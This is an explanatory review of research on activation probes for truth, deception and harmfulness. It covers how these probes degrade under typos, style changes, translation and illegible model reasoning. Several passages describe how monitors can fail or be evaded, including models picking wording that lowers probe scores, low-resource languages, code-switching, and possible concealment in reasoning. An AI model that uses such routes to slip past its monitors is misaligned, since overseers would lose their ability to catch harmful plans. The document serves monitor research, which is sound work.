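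The paper calls these slopes standardized, but some of its other slopes are well below −1, which is impossible for an ordinary standardized slope with a single predictor. These slopes are therefore useful for ranking models and probes, but a developer cannot use them to estimate how much a particular change would lower AUROC.

The probes separated true from false less well on misspelt text even though they had trained on the altered text and could learn whatever direction suited it. The decline therefore can't be explained by probes having been trained only on ordinary text. Weak knowledge of the subject matter doesn't explain it either, because Haller and colleagues found a similar decline when they used only the MMLU questions that the model answered correctly in their ordinary form.

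### Which models and changes fared worst

Llama 3.1 70B was the least robust model on True-False, with a slope of −1.53 for the non-linear probe, and Gemma-3 4B was the most robust, at −0.07. The result for Llama 3.1 70B looks dependable because the model also had the steepest slope on the other three datasets, with both linear and non-linear probes.

The result for Gemma-3 4B is harder to interpret. The linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. This could mean that the representation is perfectly stable or that the linear probe never worked on this model. A probe that starts near chance has little AUROC to lose, so its slope will be flat however fragile the representation is. Haller and colleagues left their smallest Llama model out of a comparison of model sizes for this reason.

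Typos, punctuation noise and Yoda word order lowered AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B roughly in proportion to how much they raised perplexity. Negation raised neither perplexity nor the error rate of the two activation probes, although P(True) did noticeably worse. Earlier work had found that truth probes failed on negated statements. Retraining removed the problem here, so the earlier failures probably came from the probes' training data.

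Translation was an exception to this pattern, because it reduced AUROC more than the other changes did without measurably raising perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token on average, and French text can be quite predictable even if the model represents facts differently in French. A probe can therefore perform worse on text that the model predicts well, and a monitor that used perplexity to spot unusual text would have missed these translations. Some of the drop in AUROC could also come from translation errors that changed a statement's meaning.

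### Pirates, poets and paraphrases

Changes of style can weaken a frozen probe more than typos do, even though they leave the words correctly spelt and the sentences mostly grammatical. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a system prompt told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and the probe read the activation at the end of the reply. On clean data, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 for every model size.

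Kumar then tested the same probes on eight styles: pirate, Shakespearean, childlike, formal academic, slang, robotic, poetic and sarcastic. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* on the website Paper Notes, mean AUROC across the styles fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, slightly worse than chance, for the 27-billion-parameter one. A mean near 0.5 could reflect chance performance in every style, or a probe that ranked replies well in some styles and backwards in others. A developer would have to treat those cases differently.

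Next, Kumar trained new probes on the clean data plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. Mean AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. These means aren't exactly comparable with the earlier ones, which cover all eight styles, but the larger model's rise from chance to 0.983 is too large for that difference to explain.

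Training on varied data also nearly eliminated the difference between the larger and smaller models' probes. With clean training data, the larger model's probe had been much more fragile. Kumar concludes that the training data had been too narrow and that linear probes are not inherently vulnerable to changes in style. In another experiment, Kumar compressed the activations to the single direction along which they varied most, and probes reached only 0.61–0.80. With five directions, they exceeded 0.90 for all four models. Since the information is spread over several directions, a probe trained on varied styles could rely on the directions that style affects least.

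However, the labels are based on whether the model was told to lie, and models sometimes gave the correct answer anyway. As a result, 29–41% of the replies labelled deceptive may not have been real deceptions. The high AUROC therefore suggests that the probe partly detected the instruction, which may be easier to detect across many styles than a lie the model tells for its own reasons.

Rewording questions in plain English can break a frozen direction. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A direction in activation space separated the two versions with an AUROC of about 0.9997 or higher, but the AUROC fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions. In four of the five models, probes trained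 on one set of questions had transferred almost perfectly to MMLU, so a probe can pass a test on a new dataset and still be sensitive to phrasing. This setup is further from a real monitor than Kumar's because it compares two separately trained models. Zolfaghari also found that this kind of training leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the answers contain.

### Lost information or narrow training?

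Haller and colleagues' results suggest that unusual wording destroys some of the information a probe needs, while Kumar's suggest that the information survives but the probe has learned to detect it in too few styles. Kumar's evidence is more conclusive because the retrained probe succeeded, which is possible only if the activations contain information that separates the classes. A failed retraining shows only that one training procedure did not find a good separator at one layer and one token.

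Haller and colleagues probably missed some information that was still in the model. They chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, but the information could have moved to another layer. They also read only the last token, and David and colleagues found that typos near that token do the most harm. When David and colleagues placed a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and trained their probe to read the end of it, the same typos lowered the probe's performance by only 0.6 percentage points instead of 12, so most of the information that was unreadable at the message's last token could be read a little later.

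P(True), the model's own estimate that a statement is true, supports the same conclusion for the largest model. On True-False, its slope for Llama 3.1 70B was only −0.37, compared with −1.53 for the non-linear probe. P(True) degraded less than the probe on the altered statements, so the probe must have missed information that the model could use. For Llama 3.1 8B, though, P(True) declined faster than the probes, so this argument doesn't apply to every model.

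Retraining a probe for each wording can also create differences that a single probe doesn't show. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret value of 0 or 1 and told it to reveal the value to an ally and lie about it to a rival. Jayabahu trained truth probes on the ally conversations and tested them on the rival conversations, using 14 wordings of the system prompt. Probes retrained for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same trials. For one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, even though both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly.

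Haller and colleagues were less exposed to this problem because they trained and tested each probe on the same kind of statement. But Jayabahu's result shows how much a retrained probe can depend on the details of its training. Testing a frozen probe alongside each retrained one would help distinguish changes in the activations from changes in the probe.

Some of the loss that Haller and colleagues measured is probably real, and a difference in task helps explain why Kumar did not see it. To judge whether a city is in a certain country, a model has to recognise two names and recall a fact about them. A typo in either name can disrupt that recall, leaving no clear judgement for a probe to detect. Kumar explicitly told the models to be honest or to lie, and they could follow that instruction throughout a reply in any style.

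The changes to the text also differed. Typos and punctuation noise break words into unfamiliar pieces, while writing in the style of a pirate or a poet leaves most words intact, and the models' training data probably included plenty of both styles. The choice of model may also matter, since Kumar tested only Gemma, the family with the flattest slopes in Haller and colleagues' study. If those slopes reflect real robustness, part of the disagreement comes from differences between model families. A direct test would apply both typos and changes of style to both tasks on the same model, with frozen and retrained probes for each.

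Monitoring for harmful reasoning seems closer to Kumar's task, because a plan usually runs through many sentences and the model doesn't have to recover it from one damaged statement. If a monitor fails when only the style changes, the more likely cause is narrow training data. As the spelling breaks down, it becomes more plausible that information has actually been lost.

### Reading odd text and writing it

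Researchers chose the unusual wording in all of these experiments. Haller and colleagues used software to alter existing statements, and David and colleagues put the typos into users' messages. Kumar came closer to monitoring a model's own writing by reading activations at the end of its replies, but also chose the styles. None of these studies examined a model that adopted an unusual style in its own reasoning.

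Probes may work less well when a model reads damaged text than when it writes it. A model reading a misspelt statement has to work out what it means, and may fail. A model writing a misspelt plan must already have computed much of the plan to choose the next token, so its activations might represent the content more clearly than if it had read the same words. If so, Haller and colleagues' results would overstate the danger from self-written text.

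The results could also understate how much unusual language weakens probes. The typos were placed at random and the styles came from a fixed list, so neither was chosen for its effect on a probe, and the average over eight styles hides the worst result. If a model could find wording that lowered its probe score, and training or the model's own choices favoured that wording, the monitor's performance would be closer to the worst case than to the average.

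## Do probes trained in English still work in other languages?

Translation changes nearly every word of a text but keeps most of the meaning, so it is a more drastic change than adding typos or switching style. Even so, several studies have found that some of a model's English representations carry over to other languages.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages, including Chinese, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. At each layer and token position, they subtracted a model's average activation on the harmless prompts from its average on the harmful ones, then kept the resulting direction that affected refusals most. Removing the English direction from the activations made models refuse far fewer harmful prompts in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and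 Thai had the same effect, so the models seem to use much the same direction for refusal in all 14 languages. But harmful and harmless prompts were often closer together outside English, so a probe could have more trouble telling them apart in those languages even if the direction is shared.

In a 2026 project for BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, Wiryadi tested an existing probe that detects high-stakes conversations on Indonesian translations of its test sets. Average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from the probe's synthetic training data to more natural conversations had reduced performance by 6–13%, so the kind of conversation mattered much more than the language. Indonesian is a fairly mild test, though, because it uses the Latin alphabet and has many millions of speakers.

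In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each had more than 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each had less than 0.1%. Across three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in the high-resource languages to 43.9% in the low-resource ones.

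The activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues scored each prompt along a harmful-minus-harmless direction computed from all ten high-resource languages, not just English. AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most languages, including some where the models rarely refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, a calibration failure that could cause a threshold set on the high-resource languages to miss them.

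### Resetting the threshold for a new language

The simplest repair is to choose a new threshold from a few labelled examples in the new language. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful prompts and the same number of harmless ones often improved classification. They also built a classifier that used ten directions and 32 examples of each kind. In the low-resource languages, it flagged 85% of harmful prompts for Qwen, 91% for Gemma and 68% for Llama.

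They then used this classifier to raise the refusal rate. When it flagged a prompt, they added the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, and when it didn't, they removed the direction. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, closing about half the gap with high-resource languages, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. Without any examples from the new language, the same method raised refusals of harmful prompts to 54.5%. Better calibration therefore explains only part of the increase, and the rest came from changing the activations.

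A developer may not need training examples from every language. For Gemma, a classifier whose training included examples from one low-resource language did almost as well on the others (an average F1 of 0.908) as on that language (0.912). For Llama, though, F1 fell from 0.804 on that language to 0.628 on the others, so relying on examples from another language is risky without testing.

### When harmfulness and refusal come apart

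Models refuse most harmful prompts in English, so a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones also separates prompts the model will refuse from prompts it will answer. This makes it hard to tell from English data alone which distinction a probe has learned. Wang and colleagues calculate their "refusal direction" in much the same way as Aziz and colleagues calculate their "harmfulness direction", so it isn't possible to tell from the names either.

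*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarizes a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model can comply with a prompt it represents as harmful, or refuse one it represents as harmless. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an English example in which a user asks Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe for harmful requests scored the prompt at 0.998, while a probe that predicts unsafe replies scored it at 0.069. Both probes were right, because the request was harmful and Llama declined it.

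In low-resource languages, by contrast, a monitor can often detect harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Qwen refused only 4.4% of the harmful prompts in Amharic, but Aziz and colleagues' calibrated classifier flagged 83.6% of them. A monitor can catch these requests if it has learned to detect harmfulness, but one that had learned to detect refusal would give them low scores. The difference matters even more for monitoring reasoning, because a model that is carrying out a harmful plan has not refused it.

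### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The harmless prompts in Aziz and colleagues' study came from Alpaca, the collection of everyday requests. They differed from the harmful prompts in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, so a probe could have used topic or phrasing to tell them apart in any language. Balani and Panda call such prompts easy negatives, and they tested hard negatives instead.

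The experiments used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, both compressed to about four bits per weight. Each test had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts. The easy version took its harmless prompts from Alpaca and its harmful ones from AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. The hard version took both from XSTest. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 on the easy version but only 0.534 on the hard one, so using XSTest removed at least one shortcut.

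Balani and Panda machine-translated all the prompts into nine languages. They trained a linear probe on English activations at the prompt's last token, using the layer that worked best in English, and applied it unchanged to the translations. The table shows the resulting AUROCs. The last column gives an estimate of how many harmful prompts the Qwen probe would catch if a developer reset the threshold in each language to flag 1% of the hard negatives. This estimate assumes that the scores form two bell curves of equal width.

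| Language | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, hard | Estimated catch rate, Qwen, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 94% |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 87% |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 83% |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 73% |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.974 | 59% |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 57% |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 | 41% |
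| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 | 12% |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 | 11% |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 | 2% |

With easy negatives, the Qwen probe worked almost perfectly in every language. With hard negatives, it still did well in French and Spanish, but it lost much of its accuracy in Telugu and Swahili and was close to chance in Amharic. The pattern was nearly the same for Aya. In Hindi, the Qwen probe would probably catch fewer than half as many harmful prompts as in English.

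Balani and Panda wrongly describe the 200 harmful prompts in XSTest as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". In *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the 250 safe prompts resemble unsafe requests, and the 200 contrasts are unsafe. Taken literally, Balani and Panda's description would make both classes safe, but their class sizes match the correct labels, so this is probably only a slip in the text. Even if they had swapped the labels throughout, AUROC would be unchanged, because the probe would have learned the swapped labels too.

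The test prompts are a more serious problem. The probe was tested in English on prompts it hadn't seen, but in the other languages on translations of its training prompts. With only 450 examples and 3,584 numbers in each activation, a probe can learn a lot about individual prompts. It might then classify a French prompt correctly because the activation resembles that of the English original, so the French and Spanish results may be too favourable. The poor results in Swahili and Amharic are more concerning because the probe had already seen the same requests in English.

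### Translation errors and tokens per word

Bad translations could produce the same pattern, because machine translation is usually worse in languages with less data. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English and scored how closely the character sequences matched the originals, from 0 to 100. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, but between the easy and hard tests, Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Mandarin and Swahili also had similar scores, at 62.4 and 61.9, but AUROC fell by 0.035 in Mandarin and 0.204 in Swahili. Differences in this translation score can't explain such large gaps.

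The score may miss some errors, however. Fifty of XSTest's safe prompts depend on English words with two meanings or on figures of speech, such as "How do I make my wife explode with laughter?" A literal translation could turn a harmless question into a strange or violent one. Translating it back word for word would restore the original English and hide the error.

Balani and Panda also considered how many tokens each language needs. Models split words from less common languages and scripts into more tokens, and a probe that reads only the last token may pick up less of the meaning when it is spread over many. For every word in the English original, Qwen used 1.07 tokens in Mandarin, 5.34 in Hindi, 5.16 in Amharic and 8.19 in Telugu. Probes tended to lose more AUROC in languages that needed more tokens, with a correlation of 0.59 for Qwen and 0.72 for Aya.

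Hindi doesn't fit this explanation well on Qwen. It used slightly more tokens per word than Amharic, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069, compared with 0.416 for Amharic. Hindi fits better on Aya, where it used about half as many tokens as Amharic and its AUROC fell by only 0.019. So the number of tokens may be one cause among several.

To separate the explanations, Balani and Panda calculated how strongly a language's resource tier correlated with the loss after removing the effect of translation quality. The correlation was about 0.70 for both models, with reported p-values of 0.038 for Qwen and 0.032 for Aya. These p-values don't account for the control variable. The usual correction raises them to about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence is borderline. When the researchers also controlled for tokens per word, the correlation fell to 0.28 for Qwen and 0.42 for Aya, and neither was statistically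 significant. Tokens per word had no significant effect of its own either. Languages with little training data also tend to have long tokenisations and poor translations, and nine languages are too few to distinguish these causes.

### Is the problem the threshold or the probe?

Aziz and colleagues conclude that models still represent harmfulness in low-resource languages but don't act on it reliably. Balani and Panda reply that the representation itself degrades, and that earlier tests missed this because their harmless examples were easy to distinguish from harmful ones. They are right that a new threshold wouldn't solve the problem they found, because an AUROC of 0.786 in Swahili means that their probe separates harmful from harmless examples less well in that language, whatever the threshold.

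However, their experiment doesn't show that the model has lost the information, because they tested an English-trained probe and didn't train one on hard negatives in Swahili or Amharic. The model might represent harmfulness in Swahili along a different direction, which a probe trained on Swahili could detect. Similarly, a probe trained on more styles could recover deception that an earlier probe had missed.

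The choice of layer may also have made the results worse. On hard negatives, the Qwen probe read layer 23 of 28 because that layer worked best in English. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested a different kind of probe on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it transferred between languages best at layer 19 and worse near the end of the model. Layer choice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Aya probe read layer 20 of 32 and its performance fell about as much.

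Aziz and colleagues' own results also don't show a fully intact representation. An AUROC of 0.85 would be poor for a harmfulness probe in English. If the scores follow bell curves, a probe with that AUROC would catch only about 19% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. A monitor in a language where the probe scores 0.85 would therefore still perform poorly even if a developer reset its threshold perfectly.

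The relevance of each study depends on the kind of harmless text a monitor processes. Most user messages are ordinary requests, so easy negatives are a fair guide to the overall false-positive rate, and a downward shift in scores would be the main cause of missed alarms. A monitor that reads reasoning has a harder task, because a model may discuss explosives at length while deciding to decline a request, and the monitor has to distinguish this from a plan to help. Hard negatives resemble that reasoning more closely, although XSTest consists of single-sentence prompts, not reasoning.

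### African languages and mixed languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report an even sharper loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from a public set of questions that a safe model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these questions and wrote a second version that suited the local culture. The researchers then compared the harmful-minus-safe direction in each language with the one in English, using

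share retained = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%,

where r is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on safe ones. If the harmful and safe prompts were just as far apart along the English direction as they are in English, the result would be 100%. At layer 16, it was below 10% for every combination of language and model in the main results except Swahili on Llama, which retained 27%. For the literal translations, half of the 12 combinations were negative, which means that harmful prompts scored slightly lower than safe ones on average.

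A probe that retains only a small share of its English separation in another language performs worse there, but its AUROC isn't necessarily low. If the two groups are four standard deviations apart in English and the spread of scores stays the same, retaining 10% of that gap leaves them 0.4 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.61. Retaining 27% would give about 0.78.

The results for Swahili on Qwen are hard to reconcile with the other studies. Oppong and colleagues found a retained share of −1%, which suggests chance performance, while Balani and Panda's probe had an AUROC of 0.786 even on hard negatives. The two studies used different prompts. They also measured transfer differently: Oppong and colleagues compared averages at a fixed layer, while Balani and Panda trained a classifier at the layer that worked best in English. Some of the near-total loss probably comes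 from this difference in measurement. Bad machine translation is a less likely explanation here because native speakers had checked the translations. Unfamiliar cultural references probably weren't the main cause either, since the culturally adapted prompts retained about as little as the literal ones.

Code-switching, or mixing languages within one text, could be harder still for probes. Li and colleagues applied English-trained harmfulness probes to code-switched requests on four models and found an average AUROC of 0.503, about chance. Retraining in ten languages did not help. But scores were poor in all ten test languages, apparently including English, and never exceeded 0.62, so the problem may be the test itself or its labels. The result is a reason to test probes on mixed text, but it doesn't show that mixing languages defeats them.

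### Probes for truth and wrong answers

Xiao and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" At the layer that transferred best in Qwen2.5-7B, an English-trained probe was 89% accurate in English and 79% accurate in Khmer. They then tried to repair such losses by adding the difference between two languages' average activations to every activation in the second language.

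For a linear probe, this repair is the same as moving the threshold:

w·(h + Δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·Δ.

Every score changes by the same amount, w·Δ, so the ranking stays the same. Xiao and colleagues found that applying this shift recovered much of the accuracy lost between languages, so much of the loss was a calibration failure. A fuller linear mapping, which can also rotate and stretch the activations, recovered nearly all of the rest. The activations still contained most of the information, but partly along directions that the original probe didn't use. A developer can also compute the averages from texts that aren't translations of each other, and so could estimate the shift without labelled examples in the new language.

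Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, studied a related property, whether a model's answer is wrong. They gave four models factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained small neural networks on the models' final layer to detect wrong answers. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the detectors' AUROC was only 6% lower. A model can therefore represent its own uncertainty fairly well in a language where it often answers incorrectly.

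Balani and Panda cite this result as a sign that representations don't always degrade in low-resource languages. But Datta and colleagues trained each of those detectors in the language it was tested on. When they trained a similar detector only in English, its average AUROC on the capitals questions fell from 0.80 in English to roughly 0.62 in German and 0.52 in Urdu. Adding the other languages to the training data closed most of this gap.

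The German result shows that abundant training data for a language doesn't guarantee transfer. The detectors used activations from the final layer, where Xiao and colleagues found that transfer gets worse, so detectors on a middle layer might have transferred better.

### Why French can be safe for one probe and not for another

French hardly affected Balani and Panda's harmfulness probe, but translation into French or Spanish damaged Haller and colleagues' truth probes more than typos did. The most likely reason is that the model mainly has to understand a few common words to recognise a request for help with a crime, while truth probes also depend on its recall of facts. Translation can disrupt that recall, just as typos can. In Datta and colleagues' experiments, accuracy in German was 17% lower than in English on questions about capitals and 35% lower on questions about which country a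 place is in.

The tests also differed in difficulty. Haller and colleagues still found losses after retraining on the translated statements. Balani and Panda's French score was probably higher because their test prompts were translations of the training prompts.

### Where the risk is greatest

Harmfulness probes are most likely to fail in languages with little training data, most clearly Amharic, followed by Swahili and Telugu. In these languages, the probe's scores can shift downwards, so that its threshold is no longer calibrated, and the probe can also become worse at separating harmful text from harmless text on similar topics. The risk is much lower in French and Spanish. Vietnamese, Mandarin, Arabic and Hindi fall in between, and a developer should measure the catch rate in each of these four at a strict threshold.

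Probes trained in English to detect truth or wrong answers can fail even in German or French. Some of this failure comes from poor calibration, and some comes from a change in the direction that represents truth or error in the model's activations. Some may also occur because the model can't recall the facts, so the information is missing from its activations.

None of these studies tested a deception probe in another language. If such a probe mainly detects that the model has an instruction or a plan to mislead, it might transfer about as well as a harmfulness probe. If it compares what the model writes with what the model represents as true, it could have the same weaknesses as truth probes, and even a switch from English to French might make it miss deception.

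## Do reasoning models already write in unusual language, and does it cost them accuracy?

Researchers chose the unusual wording in the experiments on typos, styles and translation. Some reasoning models also use unusual wording without being asked, seemingly because of how they are trained. Developers mostly use outcome-based reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, whatever their wording.

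### Mixed languages, odd words and loops

R1-Zero, an early experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Its reasoning mixed languages and was often hard to read. Before releasing DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, the company trained it on readable examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. A later model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still occasionally uses a Chinese word in English reasoning, such as 至少 ("at least"), although DeepSeek also rewarded it for consistent language.

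OpenAI's o3, also from 2025, came to use some English words in odd ways. 1a3orn (2025) collects examples in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work. In one, o3 uses "watchers" to mean people who might read its reasoning, a meaning that is easy to work out. Another contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In a third, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and then returns to the task in fairly plain English. Fang and Marks (2025) point out in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* that "marinade" also appeared in GPT-5's reasoning.

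These habits would probably affect a probe differently. One Chinese word changes a few tokens and their neighbours, while a long loop adds many tokens with little content, which can dilute an average taken over the whole text.

### How much of the reasoning is illegible?

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports the broadest measurement, covering 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to write less legibly. Reasoning also became less legible as the questions got harder.

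R1-Zero averaged 4.59 on the study's illegibility score, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78, with higher scores meaning harder to read. Smaller models trained on R1's reasoning averaged about 3.3. R1's score is surprisingly close to R1-Zero's, given that DeepSeek trained R1 to be readable. Either that training achieved little by this measure, or the measure overstates how illegible R1 is.

Researchers don't agree on what legibility means. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) lists earlier studies that asked whether a weaker model could catch bad answers, whether an AI judge thought a person could follow the text, or whether people found it interpretable. It also warns that text can be coherent from one sentence to the next but leave out steps that only a strong model could fill in.

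*CLORE* (2026) has GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimate what percentage of a maths solution is illegible or irrelevant to the task, and averages their estimates. This measure counts a digression in perfect English the same as corrupted text, but the two would be very different for a probe, which might handle the digression easily.

Counting non-Latin characters measures language mixing without a judge. Apollo Research found that 0.55% of reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script in GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 coding model from OpenAI, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5 and 0.012% in a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words usually made sense in the English sentences around them, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into loops. This method misses strange uses of English words, such as o3's "marinade", and foreign languages written in Latin script, such as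 Spanish or Indonesian.

### Drift, shorthand and leftover habits

The wording might simply drift because nothing holds it in place. Reinforcement learning assigns credit crudely. For an attempt with tokens u₁, …, u_N, common methods adjust the model to increase

A · Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁),

where P is each token's probability, as in the formula for perplexity. A is positive if the attempt scored better than other attempts at the same problem, and negative if it scored worse. Every token gets the same A, whether or not it helped.

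Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and a useless word appears in three of the successes and one of the failures. Training then makes the word more likely. Another batch could make it less likely, so the effect cancels on average, but a run of similar coincidences can still establish a habit. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few big games in red socks and keeps wearing them. Many training methods also penalise departures from the model's original behaviour, which should slow the drift.

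While training CWM, a coding model, Meta found that gibberish usually received lower rewards and became rarer at first. It could increase later when some gibberish attempts succeeded and training reinforced them.

Models might also write unusually to save tokens. Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so some developers give lower rewards for longer chains of thought. DeepSeek did this with V3.2, whose reasoning loses verbs and even spaces as it goes on. But a LessWrong contributor counted tokens and found that the shorthand saved none. V3.2 had abbreviated "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one, and a longer passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 with the words written out. A model that had invented a code to save tokens would presumably have found a better one, so the abbreviations look more like an imitation of how people take notes.

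The strange text might also help the model compute, because every extra token, even a meaningless one, gives the model another pass through its layers to work on the problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a test of this on one of OpenAI's 2026 models. The researchers allowed GPT-6 Astra no written reasoning, but after each question they added counting numbers, which contained no information about the problem. Adding the numbers up to 10 raised accuracy on competition maths by 2.1 percentage points from a baseline of 77.1%, and adding the numbers up to 500 raised it by 12.4 points. But filler made little difference on several other tests, and on a numerical test of strategic scheming, ten filler tokens lowered accuracy by 14.2 points.

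1a3orn also suggests that nonsense may push a stale line of thought further back in the text and let the model start afresh. The passage in which o3 steps back from its loop fits this idea, but it fits an accidental loop just as well. The essay also lists deliberate concealment as a possible cause. Showing that would require evidence that the wording depends on who might read it.

### Is the text strange, or do readers fail to follow it?

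Some reasoning looks strange only to certain readers. A bilingual reader would have no trouble with V3.2's 至少. Even apparent nonsense can have an ordinary explanation. One chain of thought contained 也不知到, which is meaningless as written but sounds the same as 也不知道, roughly "don't know either". A person typing Chinese phonetically could easily pick the wrong last character, and the model probably learned the mistake from text people had typed.

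Contributors to LessWrong have drawn opposite conclusions from examples like these. Some think o3 is an exception. In their experience, Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and many other models reason in something close to ordinary English. One of them read hundreds of chains of thought from open models and could not reproduce the illegible results in a way that seemed natural. They think most of the oddities are human shorthand and the rest come from a poor training set-up, which a developer could fix without losing accuracy.

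The other side expects wording to drift whenever training rewards only the answer, and thinks legible English is often a sign that the developer intervened. They worry that familiar words will gradually acquire meanings that other readers can't recover, as in a person's private notes, but they don't claim that models are inventing whole languages. They also object to dismissing o3's vocabulary as a few selected oddities. In some of its reasoning, "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

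Claude's legible reasoning can't settle the argument, because Anthropic shaped it. The company has said it trained directly on the reasoning text of earlier models and stopped with Claude 4.5, but the newer models first learned from the older models' reasoning. Anthropic also accidentally exposed some recent models' reasoning to the system that graded their answers. Claude's reasoning could therefore be legible because of this training, because it started from good examples, or both.

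Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI also graded models' reasoning by mistake. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects on monitorability. Still, even when a developer tries not to grade a model's reasoning, outsiders can't assume that grading had no effect on its wording.

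Training on the reasoning doesn't always make it clearer, either. A version of o3 from before its safety training used words with meanings that had drifted from the usual ones, but it lacked the long loops of "disclaim" and "illusions". Those loops seem to have appeared after OpenAI trained the model on examples that included reasoning text. The most famous examples of illegible reasoning were therefore apparently not a product of outcome-based training, and both sides had to take this into account.

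R1-Zero is the better test of what outcome-based training does on its own. Its reasoning mixed languages and became hard to read, which suggests that some drift happens by default. But most of the models examined since have stayed much closer to English than o3 did, whatever their developers did to keep them there. There is only weak evidence that models develop a new, efficient language of their own.

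Most of this strangeness looks accidental, which matters for activation monitoring. The unusual words were more common in o3's answers to difficult science questions than in tests for scheming, so a developer should find plenty of harmless examples.

Text that human or AI readers find illegible may still be quite predictable to the model that wrote it, because a model usually picks tokens to which it gives a high probability. Haller and colleagues found that truth probes got worse as a text became less predictable to the model, so a model's own jargon might not weaken them in this way. A probe trained only on ordinary prose could still fail on that jargon.

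### What happens when the odd text is removed?

The explanations predict different results if researchers delete the odd passages or replace them with the same amount of neutral filler.

| If the odd text is | Deleting it should | Putting in filler should |
|---|---|---|
| A working shorthand | Lower accuracy a lot | Restore little |
| A leftover habit | Change little | Change little |
| Extra room for computation | Lower accuracy | Restore much of the loss |

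*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports an experiment similar to the deletion test. Researchers cut off the model's reasoning at a threshold of legibility and made it continue from the shortened text, and its accuracy fell by 53%. If that is a relative fall, an accuracy of 80% would drop to about 38%.

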